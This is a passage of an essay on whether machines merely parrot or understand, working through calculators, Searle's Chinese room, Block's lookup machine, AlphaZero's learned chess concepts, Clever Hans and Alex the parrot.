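The parrot would fail on a new sum. No test on pairs up to 99 + 99 can distinguish the table from the adder, because they give the same answers, but they differ greatly in size. The table needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. A table for all pairs of numbers with up to eight digits would need about 10^16, which would take more than 300 million years to write down at one entry per second. An adder for the same numbers needs 27 units, because 27 binary digits are enough for any number below 100 million. Doubling the length of the numbers squares the size of the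 table but only doubles the size of the adder. We can therefore be sure, without opening it, that a pocket calculator that reliably adds eight-digit numbers does not store the sums.

An adder can be built from stored examples. Each unit has three inputs, so it can receive only eight combinations of 0 and 1, and an engineer could build it as a table with eight rows. One could call this parroting, since parroting includes lightly recombining stored examples, but the table contains only the results for a single column. The adder gets the sum of two long numbers by passing carries from unit to unit, and it uses the same eight rows for every sum. If this is parroting, then so is long addition on paper, since people also memorize the one-digit sums and combine them by carrying.

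A calculator's adder computes correct sums that nobody stored in it, so it isn't parroting. But it can't explain what a number is or why carrying works. If that means it lacks understanding, then parroting and understanding are not the only possibilities.

The adder's inability to explain carrying is poor evidence on its own that it lacks understanding, because people do many things well that they can't explain. A better test is a case where the reason for carrying still applies but the usual rule doesn't. In ordinary addition we carry at ten because ten ones make one ten. Somebody who sees this can work out that 7 hours 50 minutes plus 5 hours 20 minutes is 13 hours 10 minutes, because sixty minutes make one hour. A calculator given 7.50 + 5.20 displays 12.70. An engineer could add a key for hours and minutes, but then she would have supplied the new rule.

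This shows that the adder has no grasp of reasons. Nobody holds it responsible for a wrong bill either, and few people suppose that it experiences anything. The adder is harder to judge on the two other accounts of understanding. If understanding addition is just the ability to add correctly, the adder understands addition, and anyone who rejects that conclusion has to require further abilities, such as knowing when a problem calls for adding. If understanding requires an internal model, the answer depends on whether the circuit's states represent numbers at all.

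### Meaning that comes from the user

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, denies that calculators understand anything. His argument concerns intentionality, the feature of beliefs and desires that makes them about something. Understanding comes in degrees, he says, and he understands English, French less well, German still less, and Chinese not at all. He says that his car and his adding machine understand nothing and "are not in that line of business".

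People say that an adding machine "knows how" to add but not how to divide. Searle regards this as a metaphor, which he says comes easily because we use tools for our own purposes and so extend our own intentionality to them. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer, it prints "4", but the symbol means four only to the programmer and the person reading the screen. The calculator's symbols therefore have only derived meaning, which is meaning that their makers or users give them. Similarly, a road sign warns drivers of a bend only because people have agreed on what the sign means.

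Searle assumes everyone will agree that an adding machine understands nothing, and argues that a computer running a program for understanding stories understands no more than the machine does. His adding machine is therefore not independent evidence about calculators. But he does concede that it has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", as part of his case that a system can have human capacities in some area without any intentionality. Since an adding machine does not work by repeating stored sums, one of the best-known opponents of machine understanding accepts that some systems neither parrot nor understand.

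Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, goes further and denies that computers do arithmetic. He distinguishes what an agent does with an instrument from what the instrument does. On this view, when a shopkeeper adds up a bill on a calculator, she does the adding, and the calculator only manipulates electrical impulses to which people have assigned numbers. Dretske argues that symbols are information only if they are relevant to whatever manipulates them, and the bill is irrelevant to the calculator.

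If Dretske is right, the calculator is further from understanding than most people think, but it is no closer to parroting. A device that merely moves impulses around still doesn't repeat stored sums, so the calculator would still fit neither category. Dretske would object to describing it as "reliably adding", and we would have to say instead that it reliably produces displays that people can read as sums.

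### A calculator that thinks

An opponent could also try to rescue the dichotomy from the other side, by arguing that the calculator has some understanding after all. The philosopher Larry Hauser comes close to this. Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, bring together his essay, comments by the computer scientist William Rapaport and Hauser's reply, which they first presented at a conference in 1991. Hauser calls his calculator Cal and gives a two-step argument:

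1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.

It follows that Cal thinks. Most people accept both premises in ordinary conversation but reject the conclusion. Hauser considers several things that Cal supposedly lacks, and insists that critics apply each requirement to people as well. If real calculation requires consciousness, we can't verify that anybody else calculates, because we can't observe their consciousness. He thinks a requirement of free will has the same problem, since we would have to either rely on each person's private sense of freedom or prove a difficult metaphysical doctrine.

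Meaning is a more promising requirement, which Hauser discusses in reply to Dretske's address *Machines and the mental* (1985). According to Hauser, Dretske says computers lack a causal connection between words and things, such as when the sight of a dog prompts a person to say "dog". Hauser objects that somebody blind from birth can know that fire engines are red and can mean something by "red". Also, nobody can see or hear a number, and numbers don't cause anything, so it makes little sense to demand a causal connection for numerals. At most, one could require an ability to count. A person cut off from all outside sensation could still count her breaths, and Hauser thinks Cal does something comparable when it counts key presses or the repetitions of a loop.

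Rapaport doubts that Cal counts its key presses, but he thinks the point is better made by saying that Cal's buttons and display are numerals, structures inside it serve as the numbers, and the wiring links the two. His main criticism is that "thinking" can mean having at least one mental ability or having most of them. Hauser's argument is sound but not very surprising in the weaker sense, and its first premise is false in the stronger one. Cal can't set its own problems or interpret its own results, and it has no theory of arithmetic that would connect adding with counting, or the numeral "1" with a number.

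Hauser replies that this is a difference in amount, not in the meaning of the word. Lake Michigan contains more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense. Rapaport uses the Turing test, a conversation test, as a rough standard for thinking in the stronger sense. Hauser points out that his cat could never pass it, even though she knows where her food bowl is, so this standard would rule out cats along with calculators.

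Hauser seems to be right that having fewer mental abilities does not change what "thinks" means. The weak point in his argument is the first premise, that calculating is thinking. Digging is exercise, and an excavator digs, but it doesn't follow that an excavator exercises. Digging counts as exercise because of what it does to the body of the person who digs, and calculating may similarly count as thinking because of what else goes on in a person who calculates. Hauser would ask the critic to say what else goes on and to show that it happens in people. Rapaport's list is a reasonable attempt, because we don't have to settle whether someone is conscious before testing whether she can set her own problems or interpret the results.

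Hauser claims only that Cal has at least one kind of mental state with content. Someone could accept this and still deny that Cal understands arithmetic, in the sense of knowing why its procedure works.

Rapaport gives an example that poses a problem for Dretske. If Rapaport had never learned to add but had instructions for using a calculator, he would be adding by pressing the buttons, yet he could truthfully say that he didn't know how to add. He wonders whether it might be better to say only that an adding process is going on. The answer may depend on the instrument. With an abacus, the user does the carrying herself, so it is natural to say that she adds while the beads hold the running total. With a pocket calculator, she enters two numbers and reads the result. The carrying happens in the circuit, so it is odd to give her all the credit for a procedure she may never have heard of.

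Rapaport also asks how little a device could do and still count as thinking in the weak sense. One that can only add 2 and 3 is already doubtful. He then considers a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other, an example he attributes to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. His next examples are a sheet of paper with the whole equation on it and a book of mathematical tables. He tentatively draws the line between physical devices that execute programs and static things such as texts. This line doesn't separate parroting from calculating, because a memory chip that looks up 7 + 5 in its 10,000 entries is executing a program and so falls on the same side as the adder, although it only retrieves an answer that somebody put there.

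### What makes a device an adder

Both Dretske and Hauser assume that we know what it would take for a device to add. Cummins, in *Interpretational Semantics*, tries to spell this out. Addition is a relation between numbers, but there are no numbers inside a machine, only button presses, electrical states and displays. Cummins's solution is that the machine adds if the way button presses cause displays matches the way pairs of numbers determine their sums. Let g be the function from sequences of button presses to displays. The machine is an adder if there is an interpretation I, which assigns numbers to the button presses and displays, such that

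g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y).

For example, if x is the sequence "clear, 7, plus, 5, equals", then I(x) is the pair (7, 5). The resulting display y must satisfy I(y) = 12.

On this account, the usual meaning of the symbols on the buttons doesn't matter. Suppose somebody mislabels the buttons and crosses the wires of the display, so that 7 + 5 seems to give 83. We would say the display is scrambled, and we could work out which symbol goes with which number. Cummins points out that this makes sense only if the displays have a meaning in the system that differs from their conventional one. He concludes that an adding machine does, in a sense, add because it represents numbers, but that, more importantly, "it represents numbers because it adds".

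This is a partial answer to Searle. Users can't make a device represent numbers just by deciding to read it that way, because the device has to behave in the right pattern. But Cummins is explicit that this kind of representation is very different from intentionality. A graph represents data in the same sense, without having beliefs about the data. The states of an adder can stand for numbers in this sense even if Searle is right that nothing in the adder is about numbers the way a thought is.

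The condition is also easier to satisfy than it looks. The table of 10,000 entries satisfies it for numbers up to 99, so Cummins's definition of an adder doesn't distinguish retrieving a sum from working it out. To do that, we need to know the steps between the button presses and the display. The adder also satisfies the condition in more than one way. If we read each numeral n as 2^n, then 7 stands for 128, 5 for 32 and 12 for 4,096. Since 128 × 32 = 4,096, the same circuit now multiplies, on the same principle as a slide rule. Cummins can accept this because he thinks that a model represents something only relative to a chosen target, and that it is pointless to ask which target it "really" represents. Searle could reply that the question has an answer for a person, who can tell whether she is thinking about 12 or 4,096.

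Finite machines raise a related problem. The four columns of our adder can show numbers only up to 15. If we give it 9 + 9 (1001 + 1001), the last carry is lost and the display shows 0010, or 2. One could say that the adder ran out of room, or that it was computing a different function all along, one that starts again at 0 after 15, as a clock starts again after 12. For that function, 2 is the right answer. Adding more columns only moves the problem to larger numbers, because infinitely many functions agree with addition on every pair that a given machine can handle. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this kind of problem famous in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. He asked what makes it true that someone has been following the rule for addition and not a different rule that has given the same results so far, and he asked this about machines as well as people.

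We can't answer this just by looking at how the machine works, because machines break. *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms* (Raleigh) includes a remark in which Wittgenstein observes that we often think of a machine's movements as already settled and forget that its parts could bend, break off or melt. If a loose wire in our binary adder loses the carry from the ones column, 7 + 5 comes out as 10. We call this a fault because we know what the adder is for. A physicist who had never heard of addition could describe the damaged circuit as completely as the intact one without finding anything incorrect in it.

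A calculator's answers therefore seem to be right or wrong only in relation to the purposes of the people who make and use it, so their correctness is derived, as their meaning is. That is plausible for calculators, but it doesn't yet show that people are different. A person has also done only finitely many sums and sometimes forgets to carry. Anyone who uses Kripke's problem against the calculator has to explain what determines which rule a person is following, or the argument counts against people too.

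Wittgenstein's own answer is that whether something calculates depends on how its signs are used elsewhere. He imagines a calculating machine that came into existence by accident and produces the product of 25 and 20 when an animal walks over its keys. He says that "it is essential to mathematics that its signs are also employed in mufti" (civilian clothing), meaning that people also use numerals outside mathematics, for example to count eggs or pay a bill. Without that use, what the machine does is only a game with signs. He applies the same standard to people. He describes a man trained to nod at every correct step in a proof and shake his head at every mistake, who might be "otherwise perfectly imbecile". Like the machine, this man doesn't meet the standard, so having a brain isn't enough either.

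This puts Wittgenstein closer to the account of understanding as a standing in a community than to Searle's view that the right kind of brain process is missing. In an earlier text he seems to reject the whole question. Nyiri, in *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness*, quotes him as saying that "a machine thinks" seems somehow nonsensical, as if we had asked whether the number 3 has a colour, and that the trouble is not that we haven't yet found a machine that could think. If that is right, "does the calculator parrot or understand?" fails because one of its options has no sense when applied to a calculator, which is a different reason from the one suggested by the three devices. But his later remark, that we say only of a human being and what is like one that it thinks, is less strict. Raleigh takes it to leave room for a machine whose words and actions fit together in a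 sufficiently human way.

### A calculator for words?

Some people call language models calculators for words. Diehl, in *Word Calculators are Useful, but they're not Smart*, argues that language models are good with words but comprehend nothing, just as calculators excel at arithmetic without understanding number theory. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* says that a model's success on the bar exam no more shows that it understands law than a calculator's speed shows that it understands mathematics. The analogy works well for the limited purpose of showing, with a device that nobody finds mysterious, that good results don't prove understanding.

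But Diehl also says that a language model matches patterns against an enormous collection of text and combines them in surprising ways. That sounds more like a parrot than a calculator. He describes algebra software as executing predetermined operations, which is a different way of getting an answer. Somebody who calls a language model both a parrot and a calculator therefore needs to explain which parts of its work fit which description. The analogy also doesn't support Diehl's further claim that language models have no model of the world. We know what a calculator lacks because we know how it works, but we can't learn from that what is inside a different system.

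The comparison is also weaker than the slogan suggests, partly because of where the rules come from. Engineers who understood addition designed the adder's circuit to match it, so it is natural to say that any understanding belongs to them. Nobody wrote rules that tell a language model how to answer a question about tax law. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes this as AI's shift from systems built on rules and logic to neural networks that learn patterns from large datasets. So one can't explain a language model's success by saying that its designers had already worked out the procedure.

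Whether a procedure is parroting doesn't depend on how it originated. If training produced the same chain of carry units that an engineer would have designed, the network would add in the same way as the engineer's design, much like Wittgenstein's accidental machine. Researchers have found circuits for addition inside language models. We can consult a calculator's design to learn how it adds, but somebody has to investigate a learned procedure, and they may find a mix of stored answers for common sums and a more general method for others.

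A calculator is also exact, apart from faults and the limits of its display, while a language model can work just as its developers built it and still produce a false statement. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, repeats an example that explains why. The phrase "pigs fly" is more likely to appear than "pigs walk", even though pigs walk and don't fly, so the most likely next word may not be the one that makes a sentence true. Each unit in the adder, by contrast, performs only one operation, and if every unit works correctly, the sum must be right.

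More fundamentally, the phrase "calculator for words" implies an exactness that is impossible for some tasks. In Cummins's account, we can check an adder against addition, a function that would exist even if nobody had built the adder. We can check an alphabetized list of names in the same way. But no function determines the correct letter of condolence or the correct summary of a novel, so a language model that writes one can't be exact in the way that a calculator is. The model does exactly calculate the probability it assigns to each token, but people don't consult it for that.

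Mistakes don't show that a language model is parroting, since people who understand addition also get sums wrong. But the kind of mistake can be informative. A pupil who adds 57 and 65 and gets 112 has probably forgotten to carry from the ones column, which suggests that she was using the procedure. A parrot taught to recite sums would more likely give another answer it had learned. Some language models can also send a sum to an ordinary calculator. A correct answer is then little evidence of how well the model itself adds, although it does show that the model produced a suitable request.

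The last point of comparison is derived meaning, which Searle thinks is the only kind a language program's output has. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university lecture notes on his argument, uses a simple chess computer as its example of a device with only derived intentionality. The notes explain that functionalists disagree with him about more sophisticated programs. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, not by what it is made of. They can agree that a calculator is too simple to mean anything by its symbols and still expect a sufficiently complex program to do so. The calculator is therefore a poor test of the disagreement, since both sides can say the same about it.

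Hauser's defence of the calculator doesn't transfer easily to language models either, because it relied on the fact that nobody can perceive numbers. He admits that Dretske's demand for a causal connection is most plausible for words like "dog" and "red", and such words make up much of what a language model produces. One could consistently hold that "12" stands for twelve in a calculator but that "dog" stands for nothing in a language model. The language model may be better placed in another way, because its structure is richer. The adder's structure is so simple that it fits multiplication as well as addition. Presumably fewer interpretations would fit a system that captures how thousands of words relate to one another, although this alone would not give it any causal connection to dogs.

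By 2025, Rapaport was writing about language models instead of pocket calculators. He classes the models' processing as syntactic, meaning that it concerns only relations among words, but warns against concluding too much from a description of the mechanism. A human brain, he says, is at bottom a system for firing neurons, and almost everybody agrees that this firing yields meaning. Like the reply that people learn from patterns too, this comparison removes a bad argument against meaning in language models without showing that meaning is present. One could make the same reply for a calculator, which at bottom moves electrical impulses, but it persuades almost nobody in that case.

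### The calculator as a narrow intelligence

A calculator can do few kinds of task, whereas a single language model can translate a letter, explain a tax form and write a program. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) base their argument on this difference in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports their conclusion that, by reasonable standards, some artificial systems are already generally intelligent. They say general intelligence requires breadth, meaning abilities in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They give a calculator and a chess program as examples of narrow intelligence.

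Calling a calculator a narrow intelligence concedes something to a view like Hauser's, because it treats a single ability as a limited kind of intelligence. It also suggests that the calculator belongs at the bottom of a scale, with people higher up. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes this way of ranking, in which a system that succeeds at only a few tasks counts as less than human even if it excels at them. A calculator has no clear place on such a scale, because it is far better than any person at adding eight-digit numbers and far worse than a small child at nearly everything else.

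Adding more abilities doesn't necessarily bring a system closer to understanding. In his exchange with Hauser, Rapaport considers an ordinary computer that has a calculator, a word processor and other programs. He denies that it thinks in the stronger sense, partly because the programs have nothing to do with one another. He is more willing to say that it thinks if they all share their data and work as one unit. For a language model, the relevant question is whether its abilities inform one another, for example whether its calculations about a loan affect its advice about taking one. Passing tests in different subjects doesn't show that they do.

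Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects to the comment on other grounds. He says it relies on functionalism, by which he means something close to the duck test. Engineers design language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person. He argues that it is circular to use the same signs as both the design target and the evidence. He prefers to say that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law.

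This objection is weak when applied to calculators. Engineers also design calculators to give the answers a competent person would give, and then test them on sums. That test isn't circular, because giving the correct sum is what it means to succeed at adding. The objection is stronger when a test measures something that only usually accompanies what we care about. In people, fluent writing usually accompanies thought, but a system built to produce fluent writing can pass the test without thinking.

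Salvaggio himself makes a similar distinction. He grants that code either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. In this respect, a language model that writes working programs is like a calculator, and adding "as if" tells us little. He thinks consoling a lonely person is different. The model's words may make her feel better, but in his view she needed somebody's presence, which the model can't provide however good its words are.

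## Chess engines, imagined machines, animals and students

A calculator can't explain carrying, and it gets sums wrong when they carry at sixty instead of ten. These failures are separate, and other systems have only one of them. For any system that gives good answers, we can ask whether it handles new cases, explains its answers, transfers what it has learned to another task, and notices its own errors. If parroting and understanding were two ends of one scale, we would expect these abilities to rise and fall together.

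### The man in the Chinese Room

Searle mentions his adding machine only in passing, and his main example is a room in which he sits with batches of Chinese writing and an English rule book. He knows no Chinese and can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes. People pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. They have given him a story and questions about it, though he doesn't know this, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's.

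Searle's Chinese room argument targeted a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about restaurant stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program answers that he didn't, using a general description of what happens in restaurants. The person in Searle's room likewise follows rules rather than repeating stored answers. Searle claims that a person could follow any formal rules, including rules for new stories, without understanding a word. A computer running the program has nothing that the person lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand either.

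From the outside, the room has all four abilities, because Searle stipulates that nobody could tell its answers from a native speaker's. Somebody could ask in Chinese why the customer didn't pay and get a good explanation. The man inside has none of these abilities in Chinese. If a misprint in the rule book made him answer that the customer had enjoyed the burnt hamburger, he couldn't notice the error.

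The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system of man, rules and paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This assumes that if the man doesn't understand, nothing in him does. But he would tell a Chinese questioner that the customer left the hamburger, and tell an English one that he had no idea what the story was about, which makes it less strange to speak of two systems in one head. Searle insists that the Chinese system would know only which squiggle follows which, but his opponents deny this, so he can't use it against them. His stronger complaint is that they credit the system with understanding only because it gives the right answers, when the dispute is over whether that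 kind of evidence shows understanding.

The LessWrong post *A Chinese Room Containing a Stack of Stochastic Parrots* applies the systems reply to language models. It grants that a single layer of the network might be "just a stochastic parrot" but denies that a stack of 30 to 100 layers must be one too. Like Rapaport's comparison with the brain's firing neurons, this removes an argument against understanding but doesn't show that language models understand. The post itself repeatedly adds "(apparently)" when it mentions understanding.

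### A machine that stores every conversation

Searle leaves open what his rules are like. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine with very simple rules. There are only finitely many strings of sentences that people could type in an hour. Block imagines a very large team of programmers who pick out every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. They record these strings on tape. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the judge then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

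This machine is a pure lookup table that never works anything out, and Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Each entry covers the whole conversation up to that point, so the machine can refer back to an earlier remark. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that point in that conversation. Unlike the adder, it has no small steps to reuse in a new case, and when the hour is over it has nothing more to print.

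Nobody could build Block's machine. He takes an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, arbitrarily assumes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 particles. He also describes a smaller version that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say. The number of branches then depends only on the judge's 50 sentences, but it is still (10^15)^50 = 10^750. Even if every particle in the universe could hold one entry, the machine would run out of space at the judge's sixth sentence, since five sentences need 10^75 entries and six need 10^90.

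Even this count is generous, because a machine that size couldn't fetch the right entry in time. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out the limit from the capacity of space and time to store and transmit information. He reports in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that such a machine could pass a conversation test of no more than a few seconds.

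Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. A definition of life that made paper clips alive would be wrong, he says, even if we had no better one. In his more down-to-earth example, Jones plays two grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, and copies each one's moves to the other board. Jones appears to play brilliantly, but he is only passing on the grandmasters' moves, just as the machine only passes on what its programmers thought of.

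This seems right as an objection to the definition. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that such a machine is conceivable, and so that sensible conversation doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that it can still be very strong evidence of intelligence, because a system that keeps up a long conversation in a universe too small to hold Block's machine must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Block's partial answer is that anyone who requires a system to avoid enormous storage has conceded that the way it produces its behaviour matters. That is true, but behaviour can still be evidence of the inner process. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, takes the minority position that the machine's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour and not in its inner processes.

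Shieber's result rules out only complete storage. A real system could combine many stored passages with heuristics, and Block suggests a hybrid that adds a few stored conversations to the tricks of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program. ELIZA looked for key words and replied to "My father is afraid of everybody" with a stock question about fathers. Block thinks the hybrid might do about as well as most people in a long test, since people get bored, lose track of the conversation and ramble. So a long, sensible conversation refutes the extreme form of parroting, but a judge has to choose her questions carefully to refute the milder forms.

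### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

Chess has more than 10^40 possible positions, so a chess engine can't store a move for each of them. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves mainly by searching. It considered each legal move, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on, then scored the positions where it stopped. It chose the move with the best result against the opponent's best play. Suppose one move leads to a score of +3 or −5, depending on the reply, and another leads to +1 or 0. Deep Blue would choose the second, because a good opponent would answer the first with the reply that leads to −5.

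According to its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second and scored them on about 8,000 features, many of which experts had tuned by hand. At the start and end of some games, it instead looked up its moves in a book of prepared openings or in complete tables for endings with five pieces or fewer. A spectator could not have told from a single move whether Deep Blue had looked it up or found it by a general procedure.

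AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, had no opening book and no scores designed by experts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of how the game will end. A search uses these outputs to explore promising continuations, and often selects a different move from the network's first choice. The network starts with random parameters and learns by playing against itself. After each batch of games, training brings its first choices closer to the moves the search selected, and its estimates closer to the actual results. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, roughly a thousandth as many as Stockfish, the conventional engine it defeated. It needed fewer because its network was better at identifying which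 ones mattered.

McGrath and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero's network contained anything like the concepts that people use in chess. They defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to a position. A simple one is 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise, while a more complicated one measures how safe the king is. They used 116 concepts of their own, along with the parts of Stockfish's scoring formula. For each concept, they took around 100,000 positions from human games and recorded the activity in one layer of the network. They then trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of that activity, to predict the concept's value, and tested it on 30,000 other positions. They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of training. To check how much of the probes' accuracy depended on what the network had learned, they also trained probes on the raw description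 of the board and on the network before training.

The probes predicted many of the concepts well from the trained network but poorly in both comparisons. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. AlphaZero learned the concepts in roughly the order people do. When the researchers predicted its estimate of the result from the difference in pieces alone, the weights settled near the values in beginners' books, where a queen is worth about nine pawns. Mobility and king safety began to matter later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, saw the same progression in the games before he saw the other results.

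AlphaZero was trained without human games, so it can't have copied these concepts from people. The finding is therefore better evidence of an internal model than a similar result from a system trained on chess books. But a probe shows only that information is present in a form that a simple formula can extract, and the network may not use it. In the study, for example, probes could extract Stockfish's measure of imbalance between the two sides' pieces from early layers, but that measure had almost no weight in AlphaZero's estimate of the result and had disappeared by the last of the shared layers. McGrath and colleagues also studied the network only without its search, and they could not explain most of what they found in its later layers.

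Some of what is in those layers may be new to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Working on their own, the grandmasters got a combined 13 of 52 puzzles right. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they got 24 of 51 new puzzles on the same concepts right. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance had weakened the black king, which later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop.

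This is a proof of concept with four players and no control group, and Schut and colleagues concede that the players may have learned a more general lesson, to look for odd moves. The study does show that one of the abilities can exist without another, since AlphaZero finds moves that the best players miss but supplied no reasons for them. The grandmasters had to work out the idea from examples, and even the researchers' descriptions of it are tentative. AlphaZero also lacks transfer, as its chess network can't play Go or the Japanese game shogi. The same learning method mastered both games, but only by training a new network for each.

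### AlphaFold and alien understanding

AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from known structures. It also compares the sequence with related ones from other species, because positions that tend to change together in evolution often touch in the folded protein. It is often accurate for proteins whose structure nobody had determined. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) mention it with AlphaZero as a possible "alien" form of intuition. They ask whether a system that predicts this well from a vast number of correlations has competence without comprehension, or a new, nonhuman kind of understanding.

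They describe human understanding as requiring little data, simple models and clear causes. Their example is the progress from Ptolemy's epicycles to Newton's explanation of planetary motion by gravity. AlphaFold lacks most of this and can explain almost nothing. The structural biologists Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters gave it sequences with single changes that are known to disrupt a protein's fold, and it still predicted the normal shape. Someone who knew why the protein folds would have some idea which changes would stop it. AlphaFold can flag some of its likely errors, though, because it estimates the reliability of each part of a prediction, and biologists use these estimates to decide which parts to trust.

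Whether to call this alien understanding is partly a choice of words. The proposal is useful if it leads us to ask what such a system can do that a person can't, and where it will fail, but less so if "alien" only means that the system does well and we don't know how. A calculator would also fit that description for someone who had never seen one.

### Clever Hans and Alex the parrot

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin named Hans answered questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him arithmetic, and Hans seemed able to add, work with fractions and tell the date. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. Hans answered even when von Osten was away.

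The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew. In one series, the questioner held up a card showing the number Hans should tap. Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner had seen the number and 8% of the time when he hadn't. Pfungst also fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans gave the right answer in about nine out of ten trials when he could see the questioner, but in only about one out of seventeen when he couldn't. Pfungst found that people unknowingly leaned forward very slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and straightened up when the taps reached the right number. Hans started tapping when they leaned forward and stopped when they straightened up.

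Hans used a heuristic that worked on any subject, provided that the person in front of him knew the answer. He could deal with sums he had never met, so he wasn't repeating memorised answers, but he wasn't doing arithmetic either. One might say that he understood when people wanted him to stop tapping. The mistake was to infer what he had learned from the subject of the questions. He had no way of noticing a wrong answer, so if the questioner had got the sum wrong, Hans would have tapped out the same wrong answer.

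Irene Pepperberg had to rule out this explanation when she studied Alex, an African grey parrot, from 1977 until his death in 2007. Alex learned by watching two people. One held up an object and asked about it, the other named it and received it as a reward, and then they swapped roles. He came to use names for about fifty objects, seven colours, five shapes and the numbers up to six. In many tests, a person sat with her back to the tray and wrote down or repeated what she heard Alex say, so that knowing the expected answer couldn't affect how she heard an unclear sound. A spoken answer is also harder to cue by accident than tapping, because the bird has to choose one word from many.

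In a study published in 1987, Pepperberg showed the parrot Alex two objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" The right answer was colour, shape or material. He was right in 77% of trials with familiar objects and 85% with objects that had not been part of his training. Guessing among the three categories would have given him about 33% in either case. In a test of number that Pepperberg reported in 1994, Alex saw a tray with a mixture of, for example, orange chalk, orange wood, purple chalk and purple wood, and had to say how many pieces of purple wood there were. Counting everything purple or everything wooden would give the wrong answer. He was right in 45 of 54 trials (83%). Pepperberg left open whether he counted the objects or recognised the quantity in some other way.

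Alex could also be uncooperative, which makes his errors harder to interpret. A refusal may show comprehension. As O'Reilly's *Intelligence and Comprehension* points out, a dog that won't sit when told to is refusing, but a dog that doesn't do its homework has no idea what homework is. In one session, Alex kept answering "five" to a question about a different number, although there was no group of five on the tray. When the experimenter asked him what colour five was, he said "none". He had learned to say this when two objects had nothing in common or no difference, but nobody had taught him to use it for a missing quantity. He got most of the later questions of this kind right, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

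The phrase "stochastic parrot" relies on the verb "to parrot" and makes no claim about the abilities of birds. Still, the verb poorly describes Alex, the best-studied parrot, who learned his words by imitation and then used them to classify things he had not met before. Anyone who argues that training by imitation can produce only imitation has to explain why that isn't true of Alex. He gave no reasons for his answers, though, and his tests provide little evidence on whether he noticed his mistakes.

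### Rules without reasons

Richard Skemp, a British mathematician and psychologist, noticed that teachers who agreed that pupils should understand mathematics often meant different things. In *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding* (1976), he distinguished relational understanding, which is knowing both what to do and why, from instrumental understanding, which is "rules without reasons". A pupil with only instrumental understanding can divide by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying, but can't say why this works. Skemp credits the distinction to Stieg Mellin-Olsen and says he once would not have called the instrumental kind understanding at all.

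Such a pupil isn't parroting, since she can divide by fractions she has never seen. She goes wrong when a problem doesn't fit the rule as she learned it. Skemp describes pupils who knew that the area of a rectangle is its length times its breadth. Asked for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards, they answered 300 square centimetres. When asked why it wasn't 300 square yards, they said that area is always in square centimetres.

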